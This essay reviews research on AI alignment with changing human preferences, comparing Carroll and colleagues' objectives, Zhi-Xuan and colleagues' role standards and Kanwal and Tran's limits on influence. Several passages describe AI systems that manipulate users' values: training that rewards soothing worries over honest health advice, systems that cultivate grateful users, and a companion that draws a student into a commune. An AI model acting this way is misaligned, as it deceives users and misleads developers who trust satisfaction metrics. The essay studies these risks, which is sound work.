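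A critic could reply that the model omits differences between the cases, such as whether the system told the truth. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on an incomplete description, but they doubt that designers could include everything relevant. They suggest that it might help to extend the model so that each self scores both the system's actions and the change from one cognitive state to another. Ordinary Bob could then object to how the system would convert him, while Diana might welcome being nudged out of her tiredness. But the believer could approve of his conversion, and we would again have to choose between him and ordinary Bob.

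The paper concludes that each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Its examples are small and invented, so they prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would fail with real users. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends who are changing even though they have no theory of how to do it.

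### What a system can do that a person can't

Most of these objectives match a position that philosophers have defended about people. Carroll and colleagues themselves draw the comparisons with Parfit, extrapolated volition and Pettigrew's test for nudges.

| Whose scores count | Closest philosophical position | What the system does to the ordinary Bob |
|---|---|---|
| The initial self | Parfit's view that a person may act on her present aims | Leaves him alone |
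| The self of each moment | Pettigrew's weighted sum, though there each self judges the whole life | Converts him, given three days |
| The final self | The test of being better off "as judged by themselves", when people judge afterwards | Converts him |
| A privileged self | Ideal adviser theory and extrapolated volition | Depends on the self |
| Every reachable self | Pettigrew's test that people approve of a nudge before and after it | Leaves him alone |

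Serving the user's initial self only loosely matches Parfit's view. When the Russian reaches middle age, his present aims are his new ones, and Parfit's view lets him act on them. A system that serves the initial self keeps acting on the young man's aims unless its developers keep updating it.

Training an AI system also carries a danger that the philosophical cases mostly lack. When Harman imagines joining the army, it will change her in a fairly predictable way, and she has to decide how to weigh her future gladness. Training, by contrast, tests many ways of treating people and keeps those that score well. Suppose that honest health advice leaves 75% of users satisfied and soothing their worries leaves 90% satisfied. Training on satisfaction will favour soothing, even if no developer thought of it. A survey would then show satisfaction up by 15 percentage points, and the developers might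 take this as evidence that the advice had improved.

Some changes of values lead people to approve of them afterward, which is already a problem for anyone who relies on later approval to validate a change. An AI system makes the problem worse when it gains from that approval, because it then has a reason to cause the change. A person deciding whether to become a parent can't try out a thousand versions of herself and keep the most grateful one, but a system that learns from millions of conversations could do something close to this with its users.

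### The standards of a good assistant

The model counts some corrected beliefs as changes of preference, as when Bob stops wanting a video because he learns that it is fake. Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to call this a new reward function. But current methods of learning what people want confuse preferences with beliefs, moods and biases. They could also mistake inconsistency for change, such as the inconsistency Keswani and colleagues found in repeated answers about kidney patients. If developers could separate out beliefs, they could score a system's actions as the user would if her beliefs were true. The system would then gain nothing by deceiving her, but it would still need a way to respond when her values changed.

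Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that an AI system shouldn't take a person's preferences as its target. They think people construct preferences from their reasons and values, often differently in different contexts, so it is unclear what serving someone's preferences means once those preferences change or conflict. They propose that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their roles. A system with a narrow job would follow the standards of that job, and a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. They also think everyone with a stake in these standards should help negotiate them.

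In Alice's case, the question becomes what a good assistant would do rather than which Alice is right. A thoughtful human assistant might remind her of her earlier instruction, ask whether she had changed her mind or was just hungry, and then order the food. Whichever Alice we sympathize with, we can also agree that assistants shouldn't soothe people's worries to win their approval. This resembles Ammann's suggestion that people with different values could still agree on rules for how values may change.

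People may disagree about the standards for an assistant in the cases where we most need agreement. Some will say that a good assistant holds Alice to her word, and others that it does what she asks today. The people negotiating the standards may also be using assistants that have already influenced their views. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer their proposal as a research agenda and don't claim to have a decisive argument for it.

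### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, assume that AI systems will inevitably change what people want, and propose to govern how this happens. They distinguish four layers of preference: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of a person's identity, and abstract values. Their model tracks the user's beliefs separately from her preferences. It also separates what a system does from how it presents information and options, since designers may control the presentation even when training determines what the system does.

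The system would try to improve the user's well-being as best it could estimate it, but only within these limits:

- Inner coherence: it shouldn't set the layers of her preferences against each other, for example by helping her to earn so much for her family that she never sees them.
- Reflective endorsement: at the end, she shouldn't wish that things had gone differently in some way that was readily available.
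- Bounded influence: it shouldn't move her preferences too far or too fast compared with a baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: it shouldn't make the beliefs that shape her preferences less accurate.
- Empowerment: the less certain it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Suppose an AI companion had drawn the lonely student into the commune. Two years later she is at peace with herself and grateful, so the companion may well satisfy the first two limits. Only the other three could be grounds for condemning what it did. They concern how far she had moved, whether it had misled her, and how few options she had left, none of which depends on her approval.

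Much therefore rests on bounded influence, which Kanwal and Tran define as follows, again in simplified notation:

Δ(t) = distance between E[θₜ] with the system and E[θₜ] under the baseline

Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step

They describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits how far the user may be from the baseline at any time. It therefore permits a sudden jump of size δ and forbids a slow change that eventually goes further. This would stop Gandhi from drifting into murder one pill at a time. More oddly, the total budget B counts a lasting change again at every step. If a tutor makes a student value mathematics one point more for the rest of her life, then with weekly steps and a budget of 50, the tutor would break the limit within a year unless it reversed the change.

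The formula also compares averages. A system equally likely to make a man two points more religious or two points less, on some numerical scale, would count as having no influence on him, because the two changes average to zero. Carroll and colleagues avoid this by comparing all the ways he might develop and how likely each one is.

Changing the formulas could fix these problems. Kanwal and Tran present their framework as a starting point and report no experiments with it. They leave open how to measure the distance between two sets of preferences, how large the limits should be, and how to choose the baseline.

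The baseline is the hardest of these to choose. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for a teaching system it might be a human tutor. A lasting love of mathematics would then use none of the budget if a human tutor would have inspired it too. They criticize ParetoUD because inaction always passes its test, and they expect it to recommend inaction often. But their own proposal has a similar problem if the baseline is a life without the system. The further the system helps a gambling addict move from what he would otherwise have wanted, the more of its budget it uses. They accept that intervention may be right in such cases, and that we would first need to decide which changes of preference are improvements.
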